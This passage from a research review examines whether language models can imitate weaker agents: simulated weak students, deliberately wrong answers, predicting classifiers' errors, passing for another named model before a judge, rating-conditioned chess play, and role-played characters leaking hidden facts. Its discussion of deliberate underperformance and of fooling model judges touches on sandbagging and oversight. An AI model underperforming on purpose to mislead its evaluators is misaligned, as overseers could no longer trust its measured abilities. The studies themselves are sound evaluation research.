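Since the description both assigns a role and requests mistakes, the drops in accuracy could come from either. A prompt that requested the same mistakes without the role would have helped to separate the two, but the experiment didn't include one. Researchers who only need wrong solutions tend to rely less on the role. The prompt in *LEMMA* (2025), a method for improving models' mathematics by training them on errors, also begins with the role of a careless student. But it then includes the correct solution, the type of error to introduce, and an instruction not to correct that error in later steps, which rules out the kind of recovery that kept o1's answers right.

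Even asking a model outright for a wrong answer gives only loose control over how wrong the answer is. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B for incorrect answers to GSM8K questions and then for three successively worse rewrites. Across the original answers and rewrites, the results ranged from mostly correct to nonsensical.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of such requests. It is a benchmark of instructions that go against what models usually learn in training. One of its eight categories, with 186 items in English and Chinese, asks for deliberately incorrect answers. The model receives a list of simple questions and must get a stated number right and the rest wrong. One item has ten questions, including what color the sky is on a clear day and what a baby dog is called, and allows only five correct answers.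 The model is not asked to play a character, and the questions cover general knowledge as well as arithmetic.

Of the 22 models tested, all released by August 2025, 11 scored above 70% in English on this category and 7 below 35%. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 90.3% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75.3% | 77.8% |
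| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 58.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 21.9% | 20.4% |

Many newer models can evidently give wrong answers when explicitly told to. Most of the high scorers write out their reasoning before they reply, and most of the low scorers don't. The two versions of Qwen3-235B follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues think that reasoning lets a model interpret an unusual instruction and check a draft against it. This seems plausible when the model has to choose which five questions to miss and then keep count. There are exceptions, though. GPT-OSS-120B also reasons before answering but did badly, and o4-mini scored only 56% in English.

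These percentages are not comparable with the accuracies of the simulated students, because a model fails an item whether it answers every question correctly or gets six right when the instruction allowed five. In a related category, Claude 4 Opus had to put one typing error in its first sentence, two in the second and three in the third. It put none in the second and four in the third. That looks more like a failure to keep count than an inability to write badly, and it could also explain some of the failures on deliberately incorrect answers.

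No model took both tests, so we don't know how o1 would have done with a fixed quota of wrong answers. But o3-mini, a later reasoning model from the same company, met such quotas about 94% of the time. This makes it less likely that o1 scored 99% as a weak student because reasoning models are generally unable to state a wrong answer. Differences in the instructions could explain much of the gap. One prompt specified exactly how many of ten questions to get wrong, while the other described a struggling student, so the model had to decide whether he would get the sum right.

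## Do simulated weak test-takers miss the questions that real ones miss?

Unlike Senthil Kumar's group, Balog and Bakken had real students' answers to compare with the simulated ones. They had 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged eight to eleven. In a 45-minute session, each pupil repeatedly chose one of two texts, read it and answered questions about it, getting through about seven texts on average. The full set has 156 texts and 750 questions. Of the questions, 362 are multiple choice, 344 are true or false, and 44 require the pupil to tick every correct box and no others.

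The researchers created one simulated pupil for each of the 1,198 real pupils in their target half, and each simulated pupil answered the same questions as its real counterpart. They prompted the models to give the answer of a typical fifth-grader. The table compares six models, averaged over three runs, with random guessing and the other half of the real pupils. A perfect simulator would have a divergence of zero and a correlation of 1.

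| Group | Mean accuracy | Divergence from pupils' score distribution | Item-difficulty correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pupils, target half | 68.7% | – | – |
| Real pupils, other half | 66.1% | 0.006 | 0.895 |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 0.518 | 0.409 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6% | 0.634 | 0.326 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.8% | 0.646 | 0.315 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 0.679 | 0.241 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2% | 0.713 | 0.290 |
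| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.732 | 0.255 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5% | 0.773 | 0.246 |

The experiment didn't test the models without a persona, so the persona's exact effect is unknown. But it can't have lowered Mixtral's score by more than 4.4 points or Gemini 3.7 Flash's by more than 1.5, since neither model could have scored above 100% without it.

Random guessing resembled the children more than any of the models did, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, one sorts each group's scores into bands, averages the two groups' shares in each band, and measures how far each group is from that average. The divergence is highest when no band contains members of both groups, and how far apart the bands are has no effect.

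Guessers averaged 31 points below the pupils' mean, slightly further from it than the models, which scored 27 to 30 points above. But each pupil answered only about 30 questions, so luck gives guessers' scores a standard deviation of up to 9 points, and some guessers score 50% or 60%, as weak readers do. The simulated pupils' scores cluster near the top, where there are far fewer real pupils.

Guessing also did better than the models at matching which questions children found hard, probably because of the question formats. Someone who guesses without reading the text gets half of the true-or-false questions right but rarely ticks exactly the right set of boxes. Children also found the box questions much the hardest, with success rates clustering around 20%, compared with 70% to 80% for the other formats. The models' failure to beat guessing strongly suggests that their few errors had little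 to do with children's reading.

Those errors matched real pupils' errors somewhat more closely on the 82 questions that ask pupils to combine facts or judge a text. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's item-difficulty correlation was 0.405 on these questions and 0.252 on the 668 that only ask pupils to find a piece of information. Its average score was just as far above the pupils' on both kinds of question.

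### Lowering the score by force

Balog and Bakken tried asking two of the models for a lower score, which would be enough if scoring too high were the only problem. They described the pupil as a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right and makes "realistic mistakes on the harder questions." The real pupils averaged roughly two out of three, so the prompt supplied part of what the models were being tested on.

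The instruction had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose average was 27.7 points away from the pupils', compared with 27.9 under the ordinary prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed the instruction, and its average ended up 7.3 points away. The paper gives the size of that gap but not its direction, so Gemini scored either 76.0% or 61.4%. Its divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.106, and its item-difficulty correlation rose from 0.290 to 0.340. Gemini could evidently predict to some extent which questions children find harder, but not very well.

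The request is harder to follow than it looks because each prompt contained only one question. The model couldn't count its mistakes and stop when it had made enough, so it had to predict whether such a pupil would miss each question.

The researchers also tried changing correct answers to wrong ones at random, without running the model again. If the model's accuracy is a₀ and the target is a*, each correct answer has to change with probability

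(a₀ − a*) / a₀

For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this is (0.972 − 0.687) / 0.972, or about 0.29. Out of 100 answers, about 97.2 start out correct and 28.5 of those become wrong, which leaves 68.7 correct. As intended, both models' average scores came within about 0.1 points of the pupils' average.

However, the simulated pupils now missed different questions from the ones real pupils miss. Balog and Bakken calculated two kinds of correlation. Spearman's uses only the order of the questions from easiest to hardest, while Pearson's, the one in the table above, also uses the size of the differences. After the random changes, Spearman's correlation fell from 0.220 to 0.090 for Gemini and from 0.179 to 0.065 for Llama. Pearson's hardly changed, ending at 0.266 for Gemini and 0.216 for Llama. The researchers write that random changes leave the item-difficulty correlation near zero, but this is true only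 of Spearman's.

The two measures differ because the changes affect some questions more than others. The success rate drops to about 71% on a question that every simulated pupil got right, but stays at zero on one that they all got wrong. Most questions are ones that every simulated pupil got right. Only about 48 simulated pupils answered each of these, so luck moves its success rate by 6 or 7 points, and the order among them becomes almost random. The few questions that the model consistently got wrong still have much lower success rates than the rest, which is enough to maintain Pearson's correlation.

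Random changes reproduced the spread of scores surprisingly well, bringing the divergence down to 0.093 for Gemini and 0.102 for Llama. That is nearly as low as the best results from Balog and Bakken's simulator, which limits how much of the text the model can remember. With about 30 questions per pupil, luck alone produces a spread of around 8 points, even if every pupil is equally able. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) found something similar when they adjusted the temperature setting. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, the answers became distributed more like people's, but still didn't reliably match which questions people found hard or which wrong options they chose.

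### Telling a model how good a student to be

A test designer could still use simulated students who score too high, as long as they show which questions are harder than others. Several groups have therefore asked models to play students at different levels. In an early study, Benedetto and colleagues (2024) wrote GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts for different skill levels. According to Acquaye and colleagues, Benedetto's team found that the prompts needed tuning for each model.

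*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested many more models, 21 in all, from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models answered four sets of exam questions: 667 from the American medical licensing exam, 793 from Cambridge tests of English reading, and 1,338 verbal and 1,385 mathematical questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. The prompt for the lowest level in medicine was "You are a weak student with low-level medical proficiency." Other prompts asked for an average or a good student. The researchers deliberately gave no further description, to see how the models would interpret "weak student."

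The weak-student role worked most consistently on the Cambridge questions, where it lowered the accuracy of 15 of the 21 models. Even there, the changes were small, as these examples show.

| Model | No role | Weak student | Average student | Good student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.8% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 89.3% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
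| Qwen2.5-32B | 78.3% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 45.9% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 43.6% |

Playing a role changed accuracy by only a tiny amount, as the researchers write, but the direction of the change is less clear than they suggest. They say accuracy generally moved in the expected direction, yet playing a weak student lowered it in 47 of the 84 combinations of model and exam and raised it in 35. On the medical questions, it raised accuracy more often than it lowered it. The largest drop was 5.5 points, on the medical exam, by Llama 2 13B, one of the oldest and weakest models in the study.

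Accuracy changed so little that the simulated weak students' mistakes can't contain much information about real weak students, and the researchers didn't correlate those mistakes with real difficulty. They treated the 21 models themselves as a class and calculated which questions this class found hard. The correlation with real difficulty was 0.13 for medicine, between 0.30 and 0.31 for the two verbal exams, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. The figure for medicine is low mostly because the exam was too easy for the models' results to rank its questions by difficulty. Around 90% or more of the models correctly answered each of 75.6% of the medical questions, and the same was true for 70.4% of the third that medical students found hardest.

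### A classroom of three hundred

Acquaye's group got much better results from ten open models, using 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) for grades 4, 8 and 12. They knew what percentage of American students had answered each question correctly. NAEP sorts students into four levels (Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced) and publishes a definition of what students at each level can do. The prompt included the relevant definition, named the grade and the area of mathematics, and told the model to completely forget that it was an AI. A class of 300 simulated students had 75 at Below Basic, 105 at Basic, 75 at Proficient and 45 at Advanced.

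Accuracy rose with the simulated level, from Below Basic up to Advanced, though the researchers show this only in a chart and give no figures. One of their ten models, Qwen2.5-32B, also appears in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, where playing a weak student lowered its SAT mathematics score by only 0.2 points. The fuller prompt, which defines what a Below Basic student can do, may account for the difference. Senthil Kumar's long description of a struggling pupil likewise worked where one-sentence prompts had failed. However, Xiong, Walker and Jiang report in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) that when Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) told models to answer at a particular school grade, some did no better at higher grades.

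The next table shows how well the class results matched real students' success rates for six of Acquaye's models. The first column gives each model's accuracy on the same questions when it was told to solve them as an expert.

| Model | Accuracy as an expert | Correlation, grade 4 | Correlation, grade 8 | Correlation, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
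| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

When the researchers averaged the predictions of three Gemma models, the correlations rose to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. These are high enough to be useful for screening questions before a trial with real students, but they are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the three best models using the same questions.

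Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models which struggle with mathematics make better simulated students. This has some merit, since a model that solves 93% of the questions has fewer mistakes of its own to contribute, but the model family seems to matter at least as much as ability. In the table, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B are about equally good at mathematics, yet Llama is the worst simulator of the six and Gemma 3 27B is among the best. Gemma 3 4B is the weakest at mathematics but simulates students less well than both of the larger Gemmas.

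Results were also weaker on 150 mathematics questions from Eedi, a British learning platform, where Gemma 2 9B's simulated class reached a correlation of only 0.31, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 on the NAEP questions. One possible reason is that the NAEP questions are public and the models may have seen them in training. The researchers doubt this explains their results, because models that had memorized the national percentages should have been able to state them when asked, and they couldn't. That rules out the simplest kind of leakage, but a model could still find a familiar type of question easier for the same reason students do, because it has seen many like it.

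The NAEP percentages combine students of all levels, so the correlations test the whole mixed class. Nobody checked whether the simulated Below Basic students missed the same questions as real ones. Balog and Bakken's comparison also used pupils of every ability. Both studies are therefore only indirect evidence about low scorers, whose mistakes may be quite different from everyone else's.

### Wrong for the wrong reasons

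The simulated students' errors make their usefulness more puzzling. One fourth-grade question asks how many more weeks Kirstin needs to save for a $240 flute if she has saved $20 a week for three weeks. Playing a Below Basic student, Gemma 2 9B calculated that three times 20 is 50, subtracted that from 240 to get 190, and after two more confused steps arrived at 160 weeks. Since 160 wasn't among the options, it picked the highest, 12, instead of the correct answer, 9. On an eighth-grade question about average test scores, the simulated Below Basic student returned a blank answer.

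A teacher wouldn't learn much from these mistakes, though real children make strange ones too. Llama 3.1 8B could even make its Below Basic student do better than its Advanced student. When asked which of four expressions doesn't equal 2 × 5 × 8, the Below Basic student chose correctly after a remark about "fifty minus twelve," while the Advanced student calculated that the product was 80 and then chose an expression that equals 80.

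Acquaye's group also checked whether the simulated class and real students had the same most popular wrong option. They did on roughly 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. The researchers call this modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for questions with four options. But those questions have only three wrong options, so chance is about 33%. It is 25% for questions with five options. The weakest models were therefore at about chance level.

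Hayakawa and Saggion (2024) had earlier found the same problem when they tried to make models answer Cambridge reading questions like learners at a given level of English. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that weakening the model could lower its performance, but its errors didn't reliably resemble those of learners.

Simulated students can still be useful for ranking questions by difficulty, because the ranking depends only on how often the group gets each question wrong. Suppose a model playing a weak student slips at random on one step in ten. It gets a one-step problem right 90% of the time and a four-step problem right 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the time. Real students might fail the longer problem because they lose track of the question. The two groups would then fail for different reasons and pick different wrong answers, but both would miss the longer problem more often.

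A larger class also averages out more of the randomness in individual students' answers. If 70% of simulated students would get a question right in the long run, the result for a class of 50 will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points, and the result for a class of 300 by about 2.6. With Gemma 2 9B, going from 50 to 300 students raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.69, with most of the improvement coming from the first 50 extra students. Giving the students in a class of 50 varied first names raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. Names contain no information about mathematics, so the gain may come from more varied answers, but the researchers don't settle on a cause and mention stereotypes as another possibility.

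Averaging can't remove an error that every member of the class shares. If a topic is much easier for a model than for children, it will be easier for 300 copies of the model too. This could be why the same model ranked eighth-grade measurement questions much better (Spearman correlation 0.77) than algebra questions (0.45).

Acquaye and colleagues offer a further check based on item response theory, the standard statistical framework for designing tests. Their version, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability β and each question a difficulty δ, and sets

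P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − δ))

In the Rasch model, a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The researchers fitted this model to the simulated answers and used the estimated difficulties to tell questions that real students find easy from ones they find hard. The estimates from the Gemma models' answers put an easy and a hard question in the right order 77% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and grade. When every student answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of correct answers does, so this result is not independent confirmation.

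### Is the role necessary?

These results don't show how much the role contributed. Acquaye's group didn't test a class that answered repeatedly without being told to play students, so the correlations might partly reflect which questions are hard for the models themselves. Xiong and colleagues did test models without assigning student levels. They had 13 open models answer 667 medical licensing questions and 528 questions from the exam for American physician assistants.

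Whether a model got a question right was only a weak guide to how hard real test-takers found it, with a correlation of at most 0.27 on either exam. The probability the model gave to the correct option was a somewhat better guide, with correlations of up to 0.33 on the licensing exam and 0.39 on the physician assistants' exam. A model may choose the right answer with a probability of 99% or of 55%, and the lower figure suggests a harder question. So a model that rarely makes a mistake can still give some indication of what people find hard, even when it isn't told to imitate anyone.

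Researchers disagree about whether it is better to simulate students or simply ask a model how hard a question is. When Acquaye and colleagues asked models what percentage of students would answer correctly, the estimates had almost no correlation with the real percentages (between about −0.14 and 0.15). *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports much better ratings, with an average correlation of 0.41 across models on SAT mathematics. Qwen2.5-32B got 0.56 on the SAT questions but no more than 0.14 in Acquaye's test. Both the exams and the prompts differed. The SAT prompt included the correct answer and told the model to analyze the difficulty step by step and choose between easy, medium and hard. Acquaye's prompt asked for a percentage and didn't include the answer. Acquaye and colleagues may therefore have compared simulation with an unusually poor way of asking.

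Having a model play a single type of student was as likely to make these ratings worse as better. But averaging the ratings a model gave with no role and as a weak, an average and a good student raised the mean correlation across all models and exams from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to averaging out noise, and don't take it as evidence that the models understood the students.

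Xiong's group got better difficulty estimates from direct judgment by having models compare questions in pairs. Their best judge, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder of two questions only about 64% of the time, but combining at least 40 comparisons per question gave a usable ranking. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict difficulty from these rankings and simple features such as a question's length. On questions held back for testing, its predictions correlated with real difficulty at 0.43 for the licensing exam and 0.45 for the physician assistants' exam. Using the models' own answers instead of the comparisons gave 0.38 and 0.40. Using both gave 0.45 and 0.48, but the improvement over the comparisons alone could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5, a recent commercial model from Anthropic, did about as well (0.44 and 0.49) by rating each question once, with no training on real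 results and no simulated students.

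## Can a model imitate one particular weaker model or player?

In the studies so far, the weaker agents were real or imagined people, and researchers knew at best how a group of them had answered each question. If the weaker agent is another model, researchers can give it the same questions as the imitator and compare their answers one by one. This is the strictest test of imitation because the imitator has to miss the same questions as its target, not just the same number.

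Suppose a strong model imitates a weaker one that misses 40 of 100 questions, and the imitator also misses 40. If its misses have nothing to do with the target's, it will miss about 40% of the questions that the target misses, or 16. Both models will get about 36 questions right, so they will agree on 52 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, takes this into account:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

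| Misses in common | Missed by only one model | Both right | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 36 | 52% | 0 |
| 28 | 24 | 48 | 76% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0 | 60 | 100% | 1 |

With 28 shared misses, kappa is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, which is half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Kappa also falls when a model scores too high, unlike an item-difficulty correlation. An imitator that misses only two questions, both of which the target misses too, gets a kappa of just 0.06. But this version of kappa doesn't measure whether the models give the same wrong answers. If each question has four options and the imitator picks its wrong answers at random, it will match the target's wrong option on only about 9 of the 28 shared misses.

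A high kappa doesn't prove that the model is imitating anyone, either. Two models may miss the same questions because those questions are hard for both. To measure the role's effect, researchers also need to know how many misses the models share when the stronger one isn't given a role.

### Predicting a classifier's mistakes

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports an answer-by-answer comparison of this kind. Four language models with up to 15 billion parameters had to predict the answers of classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative movie reviews. The researchers chose texts on which each classifier was right only half the time, so a model that ignored the classifier and always answered correctly would match it on about 50% of the texts.

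That is roughly what happened with movie reviews. All four models matched the classifier 45% to 53% of the time, and nearly all their answers were correct. Even when the prompt included 20 reviews with the classifier's answers, about half of them wrong, the models still mostly gave the correct answer for new reviews.

However, these prompts asked for the category of each text without saying that the aim was to copy another program. The researchers therefore gave one model, Qwen3.5 9B, a prompt that told it to reproduce a classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree." Its agreement with the classifiers generally went down.

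On several other sets of texts, models matched the classifier more than 70% of the time without seeing any of its answers. The classifier gets 50 out of every 100 texts wrong, so a model that matches it on more than 70 must share more than 20 of its mistakes. The models had no information about the classifier, so they can't have made these mistakes by imitating it.

Explaining how a classifier worked usually raised agreement with it by only one to three points, and it made the weakest of the four models worse. One classifier sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons. One explanation listed words like "dentistry" and "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another listed words like "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against it. Agreement averaged 71.2% with each explanation. When the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1", the most helpful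 explanation revealed the names, which let the model go back to sorting the texts itself.

Poché and colleagues suspect that the models mostly solve the task themselves because this is easier than working out what the classifier would do. They acknowledge that the explanations may have contained little useful information. They also didn't test larger models or let the models reason before answering, either of which might have helped.

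A good imitator has to predict which questions its target will miss. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested similar predictions with models from five families and found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness than that of other models. This suggests that the main obstacle isn't that the target is a different model, though a model could be equally bad at both kinds of prediction.

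The imitator must also give the same wrong answer as the agent it imitates. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of a set of mathematics questions but scored 66.3% at reproducing students' incorrect answers. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 74.1% and 40.6% respectively. The model that was better at mathematics was also better at reproducing mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that models weak at mathematics make better simulated students.

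### Passing for a named model

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine models imitate one another by name. In Turing's original test, a human judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In this version, the judge was a copy of the model being imitated, and it questioned either another copy of itself or the imitator. The researchers ran 2,160 of these conversations.

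How often an imitator fools the judge can be misleading, because some judges accept almost everyone. Ministral 8B, a small model, accepted Qwen3 32B as a copy of itself in 23 of 25 conversations, but it also accepted its real copies in all 25. GPT-5.4, on the other hand, rejected its own copies in 32 of 39. The researchers therefore calculate the judge's advantage over guessing:

d = ½ × (share of real copies accepted − share of imitators accepted)

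This is zero if the judge can't tell them apart and 0.5 if it always can. For Ministral judging Qwen, it is ½ × (1.00 − 0.92), or 0.04.

In a smaller experiment, a third model judged the imitations. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 66% of other models' imitations of Qwen3 32B and 75% of their imitations of DeepSeek V3.2, but only 20% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% for GPT-5.4. The weaker models may be easier to imitate, or Claude may have learned less about how they write. When Gemini was the judge, it rejected nearly every imitation of any model.

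These results show little about whether the imitators lowered their ability. Of 2,817 conversations, including some from a variant of the test, about 89% contained questions from the judges about things like identity and style, while 63% contained questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic or science. Most of Claude's success at catching imitators evidently depended on style. When the researchers told it to ignore style and identity and pose at least one real problem, Claude caught Gemini imitating it in only 1 of 25 conversations, down from 22 of 40, and caught Qwen in 7 of 25, down from 24 of 25.

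In another version, the researchers also told judges to ask the hardest questions they could still solve or check themselves. Claude then caught Gemini in 5 of 25 conversations and Qwen in 15. But a judge that asks only questions it can answer doesn't test whether the imitator also fails where the judge would. A strong model imitating Ministral could answer every question correctly without giving a Ministral judge any reason for suspicion. Mitropolsky and colleagues didn't check whether the imitators gave the answers the target would have given.

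The researchers also let imitators question a copy of the target beforehand. This made Gemini's imitation of Claude practically indistinguishable from Claude, but made its imitation of the weaker Mistral Large worse. The researchers read ten conversations in which the questioning had made the imitation worse, and found that the imitators sometimes reduced the target's style to a checklist or a caricature. Seeing a sample of an agent's behavior can therefore make an imitation less accurate if the imitator exaggerates it.

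### Chess players and their ratings

Chess makes it possible to specify a weaker agent with a number. A player's Elo rating is an estimate of strength based on past results. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the first player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

A player rated 200 points below their opponent should score about 24%.

Records of online games often list both players' ratings before the moves. A model trained to continue such records can learn how the likely moves depend on the rating. To make the model imitate a player rated 1000, the experimenter writes 1000 at the top of a new record and has the model continue it. This works like a persona prompt, but a rating is much less vague than "a weak student", and the model has learned from many real games how players with that rating play.

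The experimenter can then test whether the model has reached the intended level by having it play enough games against rated opponents. To test whether it makes the same mistakes as players of that rating, the experimenter can give it positions from their games and compare its moves with theirs.

A model may also adjust to a player's strength without seeing a rating. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) trained a model only to predict the next character in game records and found that it had learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves. When Karvonen changed the model's internal activity in the direction associated with higher skill, its win rate rose by up to 2.6 times, so it could evidently play better than it usually did.

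*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained to imitate recorded games can sometimes outplay every player in them. It argues, with a proof and experiments, that a low sampling temperature makes this possible.

For example, suppose weak players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise choose among six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly will also play the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At another temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If T is 0.5, the best move's 0.40 becomes 0.16 and each bad move's 0.10 becomes 0.01, so the model plays the best move about 73% of the time (0.16 / 0.22). At a temperature of zero, the model always plays the best move.

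Most of the weak players' moves in this position are bad, but the players make different mistakes, so no single mistake is as common as the best move. The model therefore avoids their mistakes by picking the most likely move, even though it has learned nothing new about chess.

This fails when players make the same mistake. If 60% of them play the same bad move and the other 40% play the best move, a model at temperature zero will always play the bad move. At 0.5, it will play the best move only 31% of the time, less often than the players do.

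A model that has learned how weak players move should imitate them best at a temperature of 1. Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable, but this can remove the occasional errors that a faithful imitation would include.

Some later work treats this failure of imitation as a goal. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) includes experiments that train a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The training rewards the strong model for agreeing with both those answers and its own predictions. The aim is to make it more accurate than the weaker model, so correcting the weaker model's mistakes counts as success, even though it makes the strong model a less faithful copy.

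### Using a real weaker model instead

A researcher who wants to know how a particular weaker model would answer can run that model. Some test designers have used real models of different abilities instead of imitated students. Xiong and colleagues describe a study by Park, Park, Won and Kim (2024), who put together groups of models at different ability levels and had them answer questions from a database course. Difficulty estimates based on the models' answers correlated at 0.348 with the questions' difficulty for real students.

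Predictions based only on simple features such as a question's length had a correlation with real difficulty of 0.23 for the medical licensing exam and 0.10 for the physician assistants' exam. Xiong and colleagues made a useful improvement, to 0.38 and 0.40, by adding the answers of models that weren't playing students.

On the licensing exam, the probabilities that Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, gave to the answer options predicted difficulty best, while Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities did so on the other exam. Both models did better than two larger ones with about 120 billion parameters.

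Using a real weak model also avoids one problem with role-play, because its mistakes don't depend on how well it follows an instruction to make them. Dueñas, Jimenez and Ferro (2024) got a similar benefit from a stronger model by making the task harder. According to Xiong and colleagues, the three researchers gradually removed information from medical questions, so ChatGPT-3.5 didn't have to pretend not to know something. They also varied the model's temperature. The best single measure of its performance correlated at about 0.29 with real difficulty.

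## Can a model set aside facts that the person it plays could not know?

A weaker agent may reason as well as the model and still do worse because it lacks one fact. A guard who was out of the room when someone hid a key can't say where it is, and a forecaster in 2019 doesn't know that a pandemic is coming. To play either of them, a model needs only to answer without using the fact. If it uses the fact anyway, the result is leakage. People similarly struggle to set aside what they know when they speak or reason as someone who knows less, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

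Facts that the character could not know may come from the prompt or from the model's training. In video games, the prompt often describes the whole scene, including things the character can't perceive, but it can mark exactly which things those are. Facts learned in training aren't marked this way, so the model also has to work out which ones the character wouldn't know.

### The glove in the church

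Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, used 480 short scenes to test whether models can set aside facts in the prompt that their character could not know. In one scene, someone called Alex says a glove is in the church. The prompt describes the scene in JSON, a format programs use for structured data, and a field next to Alex's sentence marks it as inaudible to the model's character, Mira Sen. A companion then asks Mira what information she got about the item and its location.

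Mira should reply that she got none. But Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, replied as Mira that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, "though he wasn't speaking to me directly." In a separate conversation, Zhang showed the model the same scene and asked whether Mira had heard the sentence, and it correctly answered no.

A reply can also name the right place by luck, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In the twin of Mira's scene, Alex says that a broom is in the stairwell. Zhang scores each reply for both facts and calculates net use:

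D = I(target) − I(foil)

I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or the place from its own version of the scene, and 0 if it names neither. I(foil) is scored the same way for the object and place in the twin. Zhang averages D over many replies and gives the result in percentage points.

Suppose a model ignores what Alex said and always suggests looking in the church. Its reply scores 1 − 0 = 1 in the glove version and 0 − 1 = −1 in the broom version, so the scores cancel out and D is zero. If the model repeats Alex's sentence in both versions, it scores 1 each time, and D is 100 points. Net use therefore measures how much the hidden fact affects the replies overall, but it can't identify which replies leaked the fact.

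The main experiment used 288 of the scenes and 11 open-weight models. In some prompts, the character overheard or was told something in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, which were not on the character's list of languages. In others, the speech was in English but was marked as inaudible. Net use averaged 66.7 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 points for speech it couldn't hear. Every model scored above 45 points in both conditions.

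The scoring explains little of this. When Zhang replaced the unheard speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies named the hidden object or place. If a reply counts only when it names both, net use is still 47.8 points for foreign speech and 54.5 for unheard speech.

Misunderstanding explains some of the leakage, but not most of it. When Zhang asked whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly for at least 87% of the scenes, while GLM-4.7-Flash answered in every scene that the character understood. In the scenes where a model answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than the overall average. Two other models often misread the field that marked speech as inaudible, which contributed to the 72.2 points. Sometimes the character acknowledged the limit and ignored it in the same reply, as in "I can't understand a word they're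 saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

A leading question from the companion also increased leakage, but much of it remained without one. Net use for foreign speech was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the others had said, a question that suggests the character knows. It fell to 52.7 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and to 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next.

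Stating the limit explicitly also helped. The list of languages leaves the model to infer that a character who speaks only English won't understand Spanish. Adding a sentence that said so lowered net use by 32.7 points on average. But net use fell below 20 points for only three models, and it stayed between 39 and 69 for six.

The other 192 scenes extended the test to actions the character couldn't see and messages they couldn't read. In the half of these scenes with newly invented characters, net use averaged 60.6 points for hidden actions and 72.0 for private messages. It averaged 74.7 for unheard speech but 35.6 for foreign speech.

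Four of the models also had to choose which of two places the character would search. Changing the hidden fact from one place to the other made them 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to choose the new place. The leaked facts therefore affected what the characters did as well as what they said.

### Models that kept the secret

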